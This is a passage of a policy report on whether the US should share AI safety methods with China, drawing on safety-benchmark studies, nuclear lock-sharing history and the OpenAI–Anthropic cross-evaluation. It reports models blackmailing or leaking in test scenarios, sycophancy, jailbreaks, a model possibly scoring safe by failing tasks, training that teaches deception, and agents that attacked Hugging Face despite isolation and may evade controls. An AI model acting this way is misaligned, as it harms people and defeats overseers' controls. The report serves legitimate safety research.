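The puzzles came from interpretability research, but most of H3 and Mamba came from separate work on state space models, whose developers might have found the same weakness anyway. Interpretability researchers who discussed H3 after it appeared knew of no similar finding that had improved a leading model. All the papers were public, so American companies could use them as freely as Tencent. Even so, this kind of spillover is the hardest to control, because nobody who reviewed the induction-head research before publication could have predicted that it would contribute to a Tencent model.

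### Risks by area of research

Bucknall and colleagues also consider four risks of rivals working together: the work could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. The table gives their rating of each risk in four areas of work, with the main reason for each.

| Area | Global capability gain | Relative gain for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for sabotage |
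|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and does not improve the system | Minimal: the two sides can limit checks to properties both already know | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of sensitive hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the two sides can keep to knowledge they share | Minimal: they draw on widely known facts and can leave out sensitive topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have bent standards to their own advantage |
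| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools help capability research too, but are not critical to it | Minimal to moderate: the same tools help the rival, though partners may notice misuse of a shared system | Moderate: partners may have to describe the national infrastructure they build on | Moderate: a partner could divert shared computing power or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: they measure ability, but ways of drawing out a model's full ability help slightly | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those ways | Moderate: tests for weapons or hacking skills need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give access to a model, though harm would probably not go unnoticed |

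These ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, not measurements. None of the 16 ratings is worse than moderate, partly because the table omits alignment training and interpretability, which supply the best examples of spillover. The framework gives reasonable grounds for cooperating on protocols and verification, but it does not show how much a rival would gain from methods that change the model itself.

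Risks also vary within each area. A test for biased answers reveals almost nothing sensitive, while a test for hacking skill can reveal a lot. Verification is rated as passing along little capability because the two sides can agree in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, is less predictable because it could reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about.

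Whether a global gain in capability is bad depends on which danger a government fears. If a shared method improves both countries' models equally, the American lead, measured in months, barely changes, but dangerous systems arrive sooner for everyone. That should trouble people who mainly fear loss of control, and Bucknall and colleagues say it can be a reason not to pursue a piece of research at all, even without sharing it. People who mainly fear Chinese dominance have more reason to worry about China gaining more than the United States.

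### What safety benchmarks measure

The best-known measurements come from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which had a different purpose. *Safetywashing* examines whether tests that claim to measure safety really measure general ability. If they do, a company can build a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. A correlation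 of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are reversed, so that the most capable model is the least safe.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| What a safer score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
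|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
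| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests in the study largely tracked capability. The choice of measure could decide the result. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. Another had a correlation of 0.96 because it also rewards the model for being right.

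This table doesn't measure spillover, which is the change in one developer's models after it adopts a method. The study compares different models, so opponents of sharing can't use the top of the table as proof that safety and capability come together, and supporters can't use the bottom as proof that they don't. A large model beats a small one at TruthfulQA mainly because it knows more, but a method for raising the score might not teach a model anything else. To measure spillover, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without the method and test the ability of both versions. Ren and colleagues cite methods that made models more robust without necessarily raising their general ability.

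The correlations are more useful for judging what a rival needs. Where safety rises with capability, Chinese models should improve as they grow, and an American method adds less. Where safety falls, as it does with echoing users' opinions, Chinese developers will need more help as they approach the frontier. (The result for dangerous knowledge is true almost by definition, because the test asks factual questions and counts correct answers as unsafe.)

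### Newer tests of the same question

Later studies have mostly found weak links between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. That rating is an imperfect measure of capability, and an earlier version correlated at 0.62 with the capability score in Ren and colleagues' data. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, did not correlate with general capability.

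"Safety" may not be a single quality either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the *Safetywashing* data to compare nine safety tests with one another. Many had very little in common, and only the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. A method that helps a model resist jailbreaks may therefore do nothing about flattery or power-seeking.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed update by independent researchers, measured capability with two knowledge tests and gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models. For jailbreaks, it rose from 0.08 across 21 models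 to 0.34 across 41. The margins of error are wide, so both changes may be due to chance, and the researchers planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results.

Small samples can badly mislead in this field. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The original *Safetywashing* study covered only 26 chat models, so its more moderate correlations also call for some caution.

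The most important result for sharing is that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. After Wang and colleagues controlled for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. This comparison covers only seven developers with a few models each, and it can't identify the cause. But it suggests that some companies do something to make their models safer that others could copy without first building a stronger model.

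### What a government channel would add

Chinese laboratories can already read most published American safety research, so if Washington gave Beijing a published method, it would pass on little capability that Beijing could not already get. The relevant measure is how much stronger the exchange would make Chinese AI than it would otherwise have been.

A government channel would be most useful for material that laboratories keep private, such as test questions, incident details, techniques for drawing out a model's full ability and records of failed methods. Laboratories withhold some of this material because it could help people build weapons, and some because it improves their products and so has commercial value. Unpublished safety work may therefore pass along more capability per item than published work, which is the source of nearly all the evidence. Incident reports are a likely exception,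 since a company may withhold them only to avoid embarrassment.

Officials could also reveal useful information by discussing public research. Researchers publish far more safety methods than any laboratory can try. A Chinese developer that learned which ones a leading American company uses could skip months of experiments. The developer would put some of the time saved into safety and could spend the rest on anything else.

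### What "2 per cent more capable" could mean

Sheehan gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Whether the 2 per cent is a small drawback depends on the unit used to measure capability.

One possible unit is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or by an estimated 15 a year since April 2024, so one point equals about 25 days of progress at the frontier. The table converts four interpretations of "2 per cent" into days.

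| Reading of "2 per cent more capable" | Index points | Days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent more computing power, if a developer's supply quadruples each year | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 per cent of a year's progress | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 per cent of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 2 per cent added to a score of 150 | 3 | 75 |

The last reading is the most literal, but it is also the least meaningful because the index has no natural zero. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, 2 per cent of GPT-5's score would rise to 23 points, even though the model would be no better.

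The American lead of six to seven months is roughly 200 days. Five to ten days is at most a twentieth of that, while 75 days is more than a third. RAND's warning that a lead of "even just months" could matter is therefore a weak objection to sharing one technique of the kind Sheehan describes, unless the literal reading of 75 days is right. The warning is more relevant to a long series of exchanges, since twenty techniques worth a week each could add up to nearly five months. By comparison, chip rules and barriers to distillation could widen the gap by an estimated two or three months, to nine months.

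Unlike a one-off gain, the benefit of a tool that speeds up research would grow every year. If shared software made Chinese researchers 2 per cent faster, they would gain about a week in the first year and another week each year after that.

The index is too coarse to detect gains this small. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, a gap equal to about 80 days of progress. A government that wanted to apply Sheehan's test would need to compare the same model with and without the technique.

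It is even harder to say what "25 per cent safer" means. A method that cuts the success rate of jailbreaks from 20 to 15 per cent makes a model 25 per cent safer in one sense, but may have no effect on the chance that it escapes control. Models can also score well on safety tests for the wrong reasons. In R-Judge, a model labels records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models they scored. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest of 18 on that test, perhaps as much because it failed at the tasks as because it refused them.

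Suppose the 25 per cent did apply to loss of control. In the earlier invented example, the rival had a 20 per cent chance of losing control, with a harm of 100, and the rival's dominance had a harm of 40. The technique would lower the chance of losing control to 15 per cent, reducing the expected harm by 5. Spillover would cancel that benefit only if it raised the rival's chance of dominance by 12.5 percentage points, or by 5 points for a government that considers dominance just as bad as loss of control. A week of progress is very unlikely to raise it that much, but ten weeks might if the race is close and the winner takes everything.

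Sheehan's trade is therefore a good one on most readings, but it is doubtful whether real techniques come close to his ratio of 25 to 2. Containment and monitoring tools might do better, but training a model to reason more carefully could easily do worse.

### Gains that flow from China

Knowledge could also pass from China to the United States. The clearest example is residual networks, which came from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and whose shortcuts between layers are now a standard part of American language models. This was openly published capability research, so it is evidence of what researchers in China can contribute, but not of what a safety exchange would bring. Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs in testing and safety may just as well come from China, and that both countries would benefit from sharing them.

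American researchers already benefit from Chinese openness. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety in the United States, studied Alibaba's Qwen along with other models. In Huawei's comparison, the three safest models were a Qwen model and two from OpenAI, so Alibaba may have safety methods worth asking for.

An exchange that gave both countries the same number of index points would leave the gap unchanged. The United States would probably gain less from a typical exchange, because its laboratories have often faced the same problem half a year earlier. More efficient designs are a partial exception. RAND worries that they help developers who are short of chips, but they also help those who have plenty. A method that reduced the computing needed by a tenth would free 10,000 chips at a company with 100,000, and 100,000 at a company with a million.

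## What nuclear rivals shared, and what they withheld

Since the early 1960s, the United States has considered sharing nuclear safety and security methods with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia, and it has helped some of them far more than others. Many of these debates concerned the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock for nuclear weapons. Decisions about sharing PALs were easy in one respect, because a lock does not make a weapon more powerful.

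A nuclear weapon cannot fire until an electrical signal arms it. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that blocks that signal until someone enters the right code. Senior commanders hold the code and send it out only with an order to use the weapon, so a thief or rebellious officer who seizes the weapon without the code cannot set it off. The first American locks were simple switches with short codes. Later ones disable the weapon after several wrong guesses and sit deep inside the warhead, where they are hard to cut out. Engineers can add a simple switch to an existing weapon, but they have to design a modern lock and its warhead together.

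Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, began as a response to conditions at NATO bases. Members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960 found allied aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs and ready for take-off, in some places guarded by a single American sentry. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, argued for a coded lock. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

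### When an idea is enough

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied why the United States helped some rivals and not others. For *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases that differ in how complex the technology was and how strong the contact was between scientists. He argues that a state can share a simple device by conveying the idea, but that sharing a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions do not include, and trust built through scientists' earlier joint work.

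Trust would matter when American engineers advise foreign engineers on a modern lock. The Americans have to judge how much they can explain without describing their own warheads, and the foreign engineers have to reveal something about theirs for the advice to fit. People who have worked together for years have a better sense of which questions are safe to ask.

| Case | Technology at issue | Contact between scientists | Result |
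|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early PALs, simple enough to describe in a speech | Occasional meetings | Americans passed on the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | PALs and other warhead safety methods, by then complex | Visits, then a closely supervised exchange | Washington withheld PALs but shared ways of guarding nuclear material |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PALs | Very little | Washington withheld PALs but gave other security aid |
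| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security | Frequent joint work | The two sides shared methods for over a decade |

### The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the new locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences on reducing the risk of war. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block the arming signal, they could design one themselves, without needing an American switch or worrying about what it might contain.

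The Soviet case is weak evidence for RAND's view that earlier contact between experts made sharing easier. Pugwash helped convey the message, but a public speech does not depend on personal trust. The later work with Russia supports RAND's view much better.

It is not clear that the American hints changed anything. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote in a 1993 book that Soviet missile crews needed codes from the General Staff to launch. But Soviet leaders had always watched their officers closely and had their own reasons to want such locks. Nobody has shown publicly that the idea came from the United States, or that Moscow adopted it sooner because of McNaughton.

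Locks on nuclear weapons may not be used properly, even in the country that invented them. Blair wrote in 2004 that the US Strategic Air Command had for years set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros. The Air Force denies this.

### Russia, 1994 to 2007

American and Russian weapons scientists began working together after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Russia's weapons complex was short of money and in political turmoil, and Washington feared that warheads, nuclear material or scientists might end up elsewhere. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and first visited its Russian counterpart in 1992, recalls this programme and a smaller one with China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

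The work on warheads went on under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the two governments agreed to in December 1994. Scientists from both countries worked on storing and monitoring fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel a bomb, and on verifying that a warhead had been taken apart. They agreed on security rules in advance and discussed procedures and general techniques instead of particular weapon designs.

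This case fits Ding's theory best, because scientists who met often shared complex knowledge. But Russia also had less to gain from American secrets than other recipients would have. Hecker counts 715 Soviet nuclear tests and 1,054 American ones, and he describes the two sides as working together as peers. Learning how Americans protect stored warheads was unlikely to teach Russian experts much about building better ones.

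### China's requests for help

Agnew had argued for the first American PALs. In the early 1980s, after leaving Los Alamos for private industry, he became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with the locks, and he took their request to Washington. According to Hecker, officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, and Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted.

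The legal argument looks weak. The treaty bars nuclear powers from transferring weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear states acquire them. A lock is not a weapon, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear power because it tested a bomb before 1967.

Ding's Chinese case covers 1990 to 1999, when American scientists made nine trips to China and the Chinese again asked about PALs. The contacts also served American intelligence. Of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in June 1990, three worked on analyzing foreign weapons, and Hecker says their hosts knew it.

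By May 1994, scientists at Los Alamos were worried about the safety of Chinese warheads. In a paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues wrote that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through careful handling. The warheads did not seem to be one-point safe, meaning that an accidental explosion at any single point of the conventional charge will not cause a significant nuclear one. China also appeared not to use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Hecker and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. This guess by outsiders remains the most specific public indication that China acquired them.

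Chinese scientists told Hecker in October 1994 that they were particularly interested in making warheads safe by design. He recommended this as one of four subjects for an exchange, along with basic science, nonproliferation and converting defence work to civilian use. The State Department approved only nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the programme. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. American help with warhead safety never went beyond early conversations.

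### What the Cox committee alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved the classified report, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. A declassified version appeared in May 1999.

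The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. These included the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles and the most sophisticated in the American arsenal. The committee said Chinese agencies had pieced together small bits of information from spies, open publications and conversations with laboratory scientists. It judged that this had saved China years of work and kept it from pursuing designs that would have failed. China had conducted only 45 nuclear tests, which the committee thought too few to develop modern warheads on its own. The committee also believed that Chinese intelligence almost certainly still had sources inside the laboratories.

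The main public evidence was a Chinese document, marked secret, that contained design details of the W-88. An informant gave it to the CIA in 1995. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but its analysts still concluded that the document contained American design information.

The committee had little time to examine this evidence. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, writes in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* (1999), an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine, that the committee's staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998 and that the committee heard testimony on two days. He calls the record "much thinner" than the one on the satellite companies. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) reports that he also called it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets gave China design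 information on a par with America's own.

A group brought together by Stanford University went further in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), objecting that the committee never separated what China stole from what it read in public sources or worked out for itself. The group also thinks it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. But China could have tried out stolen ideas before it stopped testing in July 1996, which weakens this second objection. The group acknowledges that some of the committee's evidence may be in the part of the committee's report that is still secret.

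American intelligence agencies took a position between the two. In April 1999 they found that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage, thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It found no sign yet of improvements to the weapons China had in service. The panel also recommended a separate study of contacts between the laboratories, noting that such contacts might have value for safety.

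Hecker accepts that China obtained American secrets through espionage, but he disputes that its weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. He also says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He has a personal stake, since he ran the laboratory for most of the period in question. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected of spying, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker thinks that charge understated how serious Lee's security violations were.

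The best-documented losses probably did not come through the official exchange, which held its first joint workshops in 1996. The committee dated one theft to the late 1970s, and the CIA received the W-88 document in 1995. But Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, so the dates do not rule out leaks through earlier, less formal contacts.

China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the report. In 2004, Hecker began trying to revive the exchange. The Chinese general in charge asked for a letter from Washington confirming that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials were willing to say it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The wording mattered to the Chinese scientists because many people in China had believed the report. Even relatives and friends of the country's weapons pioneers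 thought their work had been copied. Public accusations of theft can therefore make it harder for the accused to accept help later. American agencies have now made such accusations against six of China's main AI developers.

### What the exchange with China achieved

Hecker's strongest examples of success concern nuclear material. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn how to measure and account for the material. They later laid the foundation of China's own system, beginning with its two nuclear power plants. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and record-keeping to protect a site. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

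All this involved China's civilian institutes, and what happened at its weapons sites is less clear. Hecker says that he and his colleagues lost sight of those sites after 1999 and are not sure how much of the new practice the sites adopted. He still believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institutes passed on what they had learned. His opinion is informed by about 40 visits to China, but he offers no measurements to support it.

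The United States gained a limited view of a very secret programme. Hecker spent the first week of October 1994 with the scientists who designed China's warheads. He did not know that they were carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

China also learned how Americans organised research, trained young scientists and checked computer models against experiments, which no security officer was watching for. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors cared more about these methods than about particular facts. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along similar lines and gave them a graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Hecker uses this history to argue that China did not depend on stolen blueprints. It also gives some support to opponents of exchanges, since knowledge of how to run a laboratory stays useful for longer than a secret design. But most of this knowledge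 came from open publications and from students and scientists returning from American universities, so the official exchange can have added only a little.

China's weapons programme continued after the exchange ended. According to Hecker, Chinese weapons scientists kept working with Russian ones, mainly on weapons-relevant research rather than security, and China now has perhaps 600 warheads. Official contact between the United States and China on nuclear security has since lapsed too. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit, experts from the two countries met unofficially in July 2026 at a training centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

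### Pakistan, 1998 to 2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Washington considered sharing permissive action links (PALs) and decided against it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle than it had been with China, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power.

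Americans worried that locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Outsiders believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Separate storage made an accident or theft less likely, but a commander who trusted the locks might have been more willing to keep complete weapons close to their launchers.

The early American locks had this kind of effect, since they answered some objections in Congress and the armed aircraft in Europe stayed on alert. But those aircraft had already been on alert without locks, so the locks probably made an existing practice safer. Pakistan's later behaviour also suggests that withholding PALs gave Washington little control over the readiness of Pakistan's weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile for battlefield use, a type that is hard to keep disassembled during a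 crisis.

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable Pakistani warheads. An American denial would not have removed this suspicion, and a thorough inspection would have taught Pakistan how American locks work. Pakistani officials have since said that the country developed its own coded locks, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

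Describing the idea of a lock avoids this problem, because the recipient builds the device and knows what is in it. This approach works only if the recipient's engineers can turn the idea into a working lock by themselves.

### How well Ding's theory explains the cases

China's requests fit the theory in one important way. McNaughton had spoken publicly about the locks in 1962, so Chinese officials could have known the basic idea for almost 20 years when they asked Agnew for help. They would have had little reason to ask if the idea alone had been enough to build the kind of lock they wanted.

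But the American refusals had little to do with what scientists could explain to each other. Because of the treaty, officials turned down the request Agnew brought before any engineer had tried to explain a modern lock to a Chinese colleague. In 1994 scientists on both sides wanted to discuss warhead safety, but the State Department excluded the topic. Hecker writes that his laboratory then lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists. In this case weak contact resulted partly from the government's decision to withhold, so it cannot fully explain that decision.

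Other differences between the cases could explain the results about as well. The United States was most generous to Russia in the 1990s, when it feared Russian disorder more than Russian strength and Russia already knew most of what it might have learned from American help. China was further behind and had more to gain. A much simpler theory, that states help rivals whose weakness frightens them and who have little to learn, would also predict more help for Russia than for China. It fits the Soviet Union in 1962 less well, which was strong and hostile, but the United States gave up almost nothing by helping.

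Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. In all four, the United States was the country deciding whether to share, so the pattern may reflect American law and politics more than how rivals behave in general. Interviews are also biased, because people who spent years building contacts with foreign scientists are likely to think those contacts mattered.

Russia's suspected help to China would be a useful fifth case with a different donor. Hecker dates the renewed ties between Russian and Chinese weapons scientists to 1992, after a break of about 30 years. If Russia did pass on PALs by 1994, either two years of contact were enough to transfer a complex device, which would weaken Ding's theory, or the locks were simple, which would support it. Too little about the episode is public to tell which.

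The theory is also only about whether states share, so it doesn't address whether sharing makes anyone safer. Even in the Russian case, showing a benefit would require evidence that sharing prevented accidents or thefts that would otherwise have happened.

Despite these doubts, the distinction between simple and complex techniques is useful. A state can explain a simple idea to a rival in a speech, but helping with a complicated system requires people from both states to work together for years, with their governments' permission.

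### Which AI techniques resemble a lock

Early PALs were easy to share because they were separate from the warhead and added nothing to its explosive yield. An AI safety technique is similar if a developer can describe it without explaining how the model works and it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. The table compares several AI safety techniques with their rough nuclear counterparts.

| AI technique | Closest nuclear counterpart | How far the comparison holds |
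|---|---|---|
| Requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights | Early PAL | Closely: the control is outside the model and adds nothing to its abilities |
| Limiting which tools and networks an AI agent can reach | Early PAL | Partly: the control is separate, but the agent may find a way round it |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Instruments that measure nuclear material | Partly: a test need not change the model, but it can reveal sensitive knowledge |
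| Explaining the technical cause of an AI incident | Finding out why a rocket failed | Partly: the explanation prevents accidents and can also improve performance |
| Alignment training | One-point safety | Closely: both change the system itself, so advice requires knowledge of its design |

Much of the debate about sharing concerns the last row, and the PAL is a misleading precedent for it. Making a warhead one-point safe means changing its design, so American experts could not have given China detailed advice about that without discussing how warheads work. A laboratory that helps a rival with alignment training faces the same difficulty, because the training shapes how the model behaves in all its work.

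Even a nuclear safety measure can have military uses. The Cox committee listed technical information about insensitive high explosives among the secrets China had acquired. These explosives make accidents less likely, but the committee noted that they also have advantages for warheads on mobile missiles, which are hard for an enemy to find and destroy. Similarly, an AI agent that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is easier to use in a weapon.

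Helping a rival investigate accidents can also make it stronger. The two satellite companies that the Cox committee investigated had taken part in inquiries into failed Chinese rocket launches. Spratt reports that the committee found China's rockets and missiles may have become more reliable as a result, but gained no range, payload or accuracy. The companies later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million. A detailed explanation of why an AI agent failed could likewise strengthen a rival, but a warning that it had failed, with no explanation, would not.

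Permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, only have to stop people, and their designers could list most of the ways a thief might attack one. Controls on an AI agent also have to stop the agent itself, which may try to get around them. OpenAI's agents, for example, were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face. A rival that copied such a control could also copy its weaknesses, and would need the original developer to share each one it found.

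AI safety techniques also go out of date much faster than nuclear ones. The idea of a coded switch was still worth requesting about 20 years after McNaughton's speech. A defence against harmful requests may have to change with every new model, and the strongest models of one year can look ordinary the next. Sharing these methods once would therefore achieve little. Rivals would need regular contact, like that which American and Russian weapons scientists kept up for more than a decade. American and Chinese weapons scientists had only begun such contact when it ended in 1999.

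## Do safety methods work in another laboratory?

A safety method that works on an American model may fail on a Chinese one, even if the Chinese laboratory follows the instructions exactly. Developers build their models differently, train them on different data and reward them for different things.

A method for making Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, more honest shows what can go wrong. An AI agent devised it for a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The model first answers a plain question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" It then gets the same question with pressure added, such as a $200 tip for telling the user what he wants to hear, and learns to repeat its plain answer.

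The method changes only the attention layers, where a transformer compares words. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS also has Mamba layers, which have no attention, so its engineers would have to decide what else to change. The method also treats the model's own plain answers as correct. If a model's training data taught it something false, the method would train it to keep giving the false answer.

Later training can undo the benefit. A developer that rewards a model for passing tests, no matter how it passes them, may teach it to deceive again. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Settings that work for a model with two billion parameters may also be wrong for one with several hundred billion. Engineers often choose such settings from experience, the kind of tacit knowledge that Ding thinks complex nuclear technology required.

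### What the receiver needs

| What a laboratory shares | What the receiver needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A written test | A way to question the model, and a grader who judges answers as the sender would | The test targets weaknesses of the sender's models and misses those of the receiver's |
| Open software | A compatible model interface, and engineers who can adapt the program | The program mishandles the other model's format |
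| A training method | The model's weights, chips, suitable data, several tests, and staff who can adjust the method | The gain disappears on another model, or costs too much ability |

Written tests require the least from the receiving laboratory, but they only find problems. Training methods can fix problems inside the model, but they require the most from the laboratory.

Software that surrounds a model falls between the two. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, recommends that the two countries discuss content filters, limits on what agents may execute, and usage restrictions, because developers can explain these without revealing how they build their models. These tools should also be among the easiest to install elsewhere. But they suit Chinese developers less well than American ones, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model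 can run it without the filter.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe an agent that played users and made up situations for the models. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, which another copy of Claude graded, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. On most tests, o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped with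 clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event.

The tests therefore produced useful results in another company's models, but not all of them worked:

- Anthropic could not test o3-pro, because its tools did not fit that model's interface.
- It could not use any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning.
- Its text format for using software tools suited Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of transcripts, which muddied the results on deception and self-preservation.
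- It had to alter its blackmail scenarios for o3 and o4-mini. They blackmailed someone in 9 and 1 per cent of trials, but these figures are not comparable with those for other models.

One of OpenAI's tests replays conversations in which human testers had talked OpenAI's models into breaking their instructions. The Claude models did very well, even better than o3, and OpenAI (2025) says it expected this because the attacks targeted its own models. A laboratory that uses a rival's test can pass it for the same reason and learn little about its own weaknesses. Automatic grading errors also made the Claude models look worse than o3 in one jailbreak scenario, until OpenAI allowed for them.

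Conditions were favourable because OpenAI and Anthropic work in the same language, under the same laws and with similar tools, and both wanted the exercise to succeed. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall, but Bowman and colleagues report that direct coordination takes a lot of work and expect it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They think publishing test materials will reach more developers.

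Both companies soon released models that they described as better on some of the same problems, but the exchange may not have caused the improvement. OpenAI writes that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on.

### Tests of Chinese models

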